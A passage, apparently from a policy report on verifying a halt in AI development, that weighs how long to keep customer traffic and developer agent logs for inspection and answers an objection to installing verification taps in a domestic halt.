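Deleting records quickly would reduce the damage from a break-in, and Baker and colleagues suggest keeping data for perhaps only days when nothing looks wrong. But this would leave little to examine if a whistleblower came forward a month later. A compromise would be to delete most customer traffic after a few days but keep the logs of the developer's own agents encrypted on site until the halt ends. The operator already has these logs, so keeping them longer adds less risk than giving anyone else a copy.

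For a domestic halt, the objection is a good reason to start with meters, records and inspectors, and to install taps only where the developer runs its own research and safety work. It is a weaker reason to reject verification altogether, because the sealed room can be designed to release almost nothing, and the developer's own staff already have far more access than the verifier needs.
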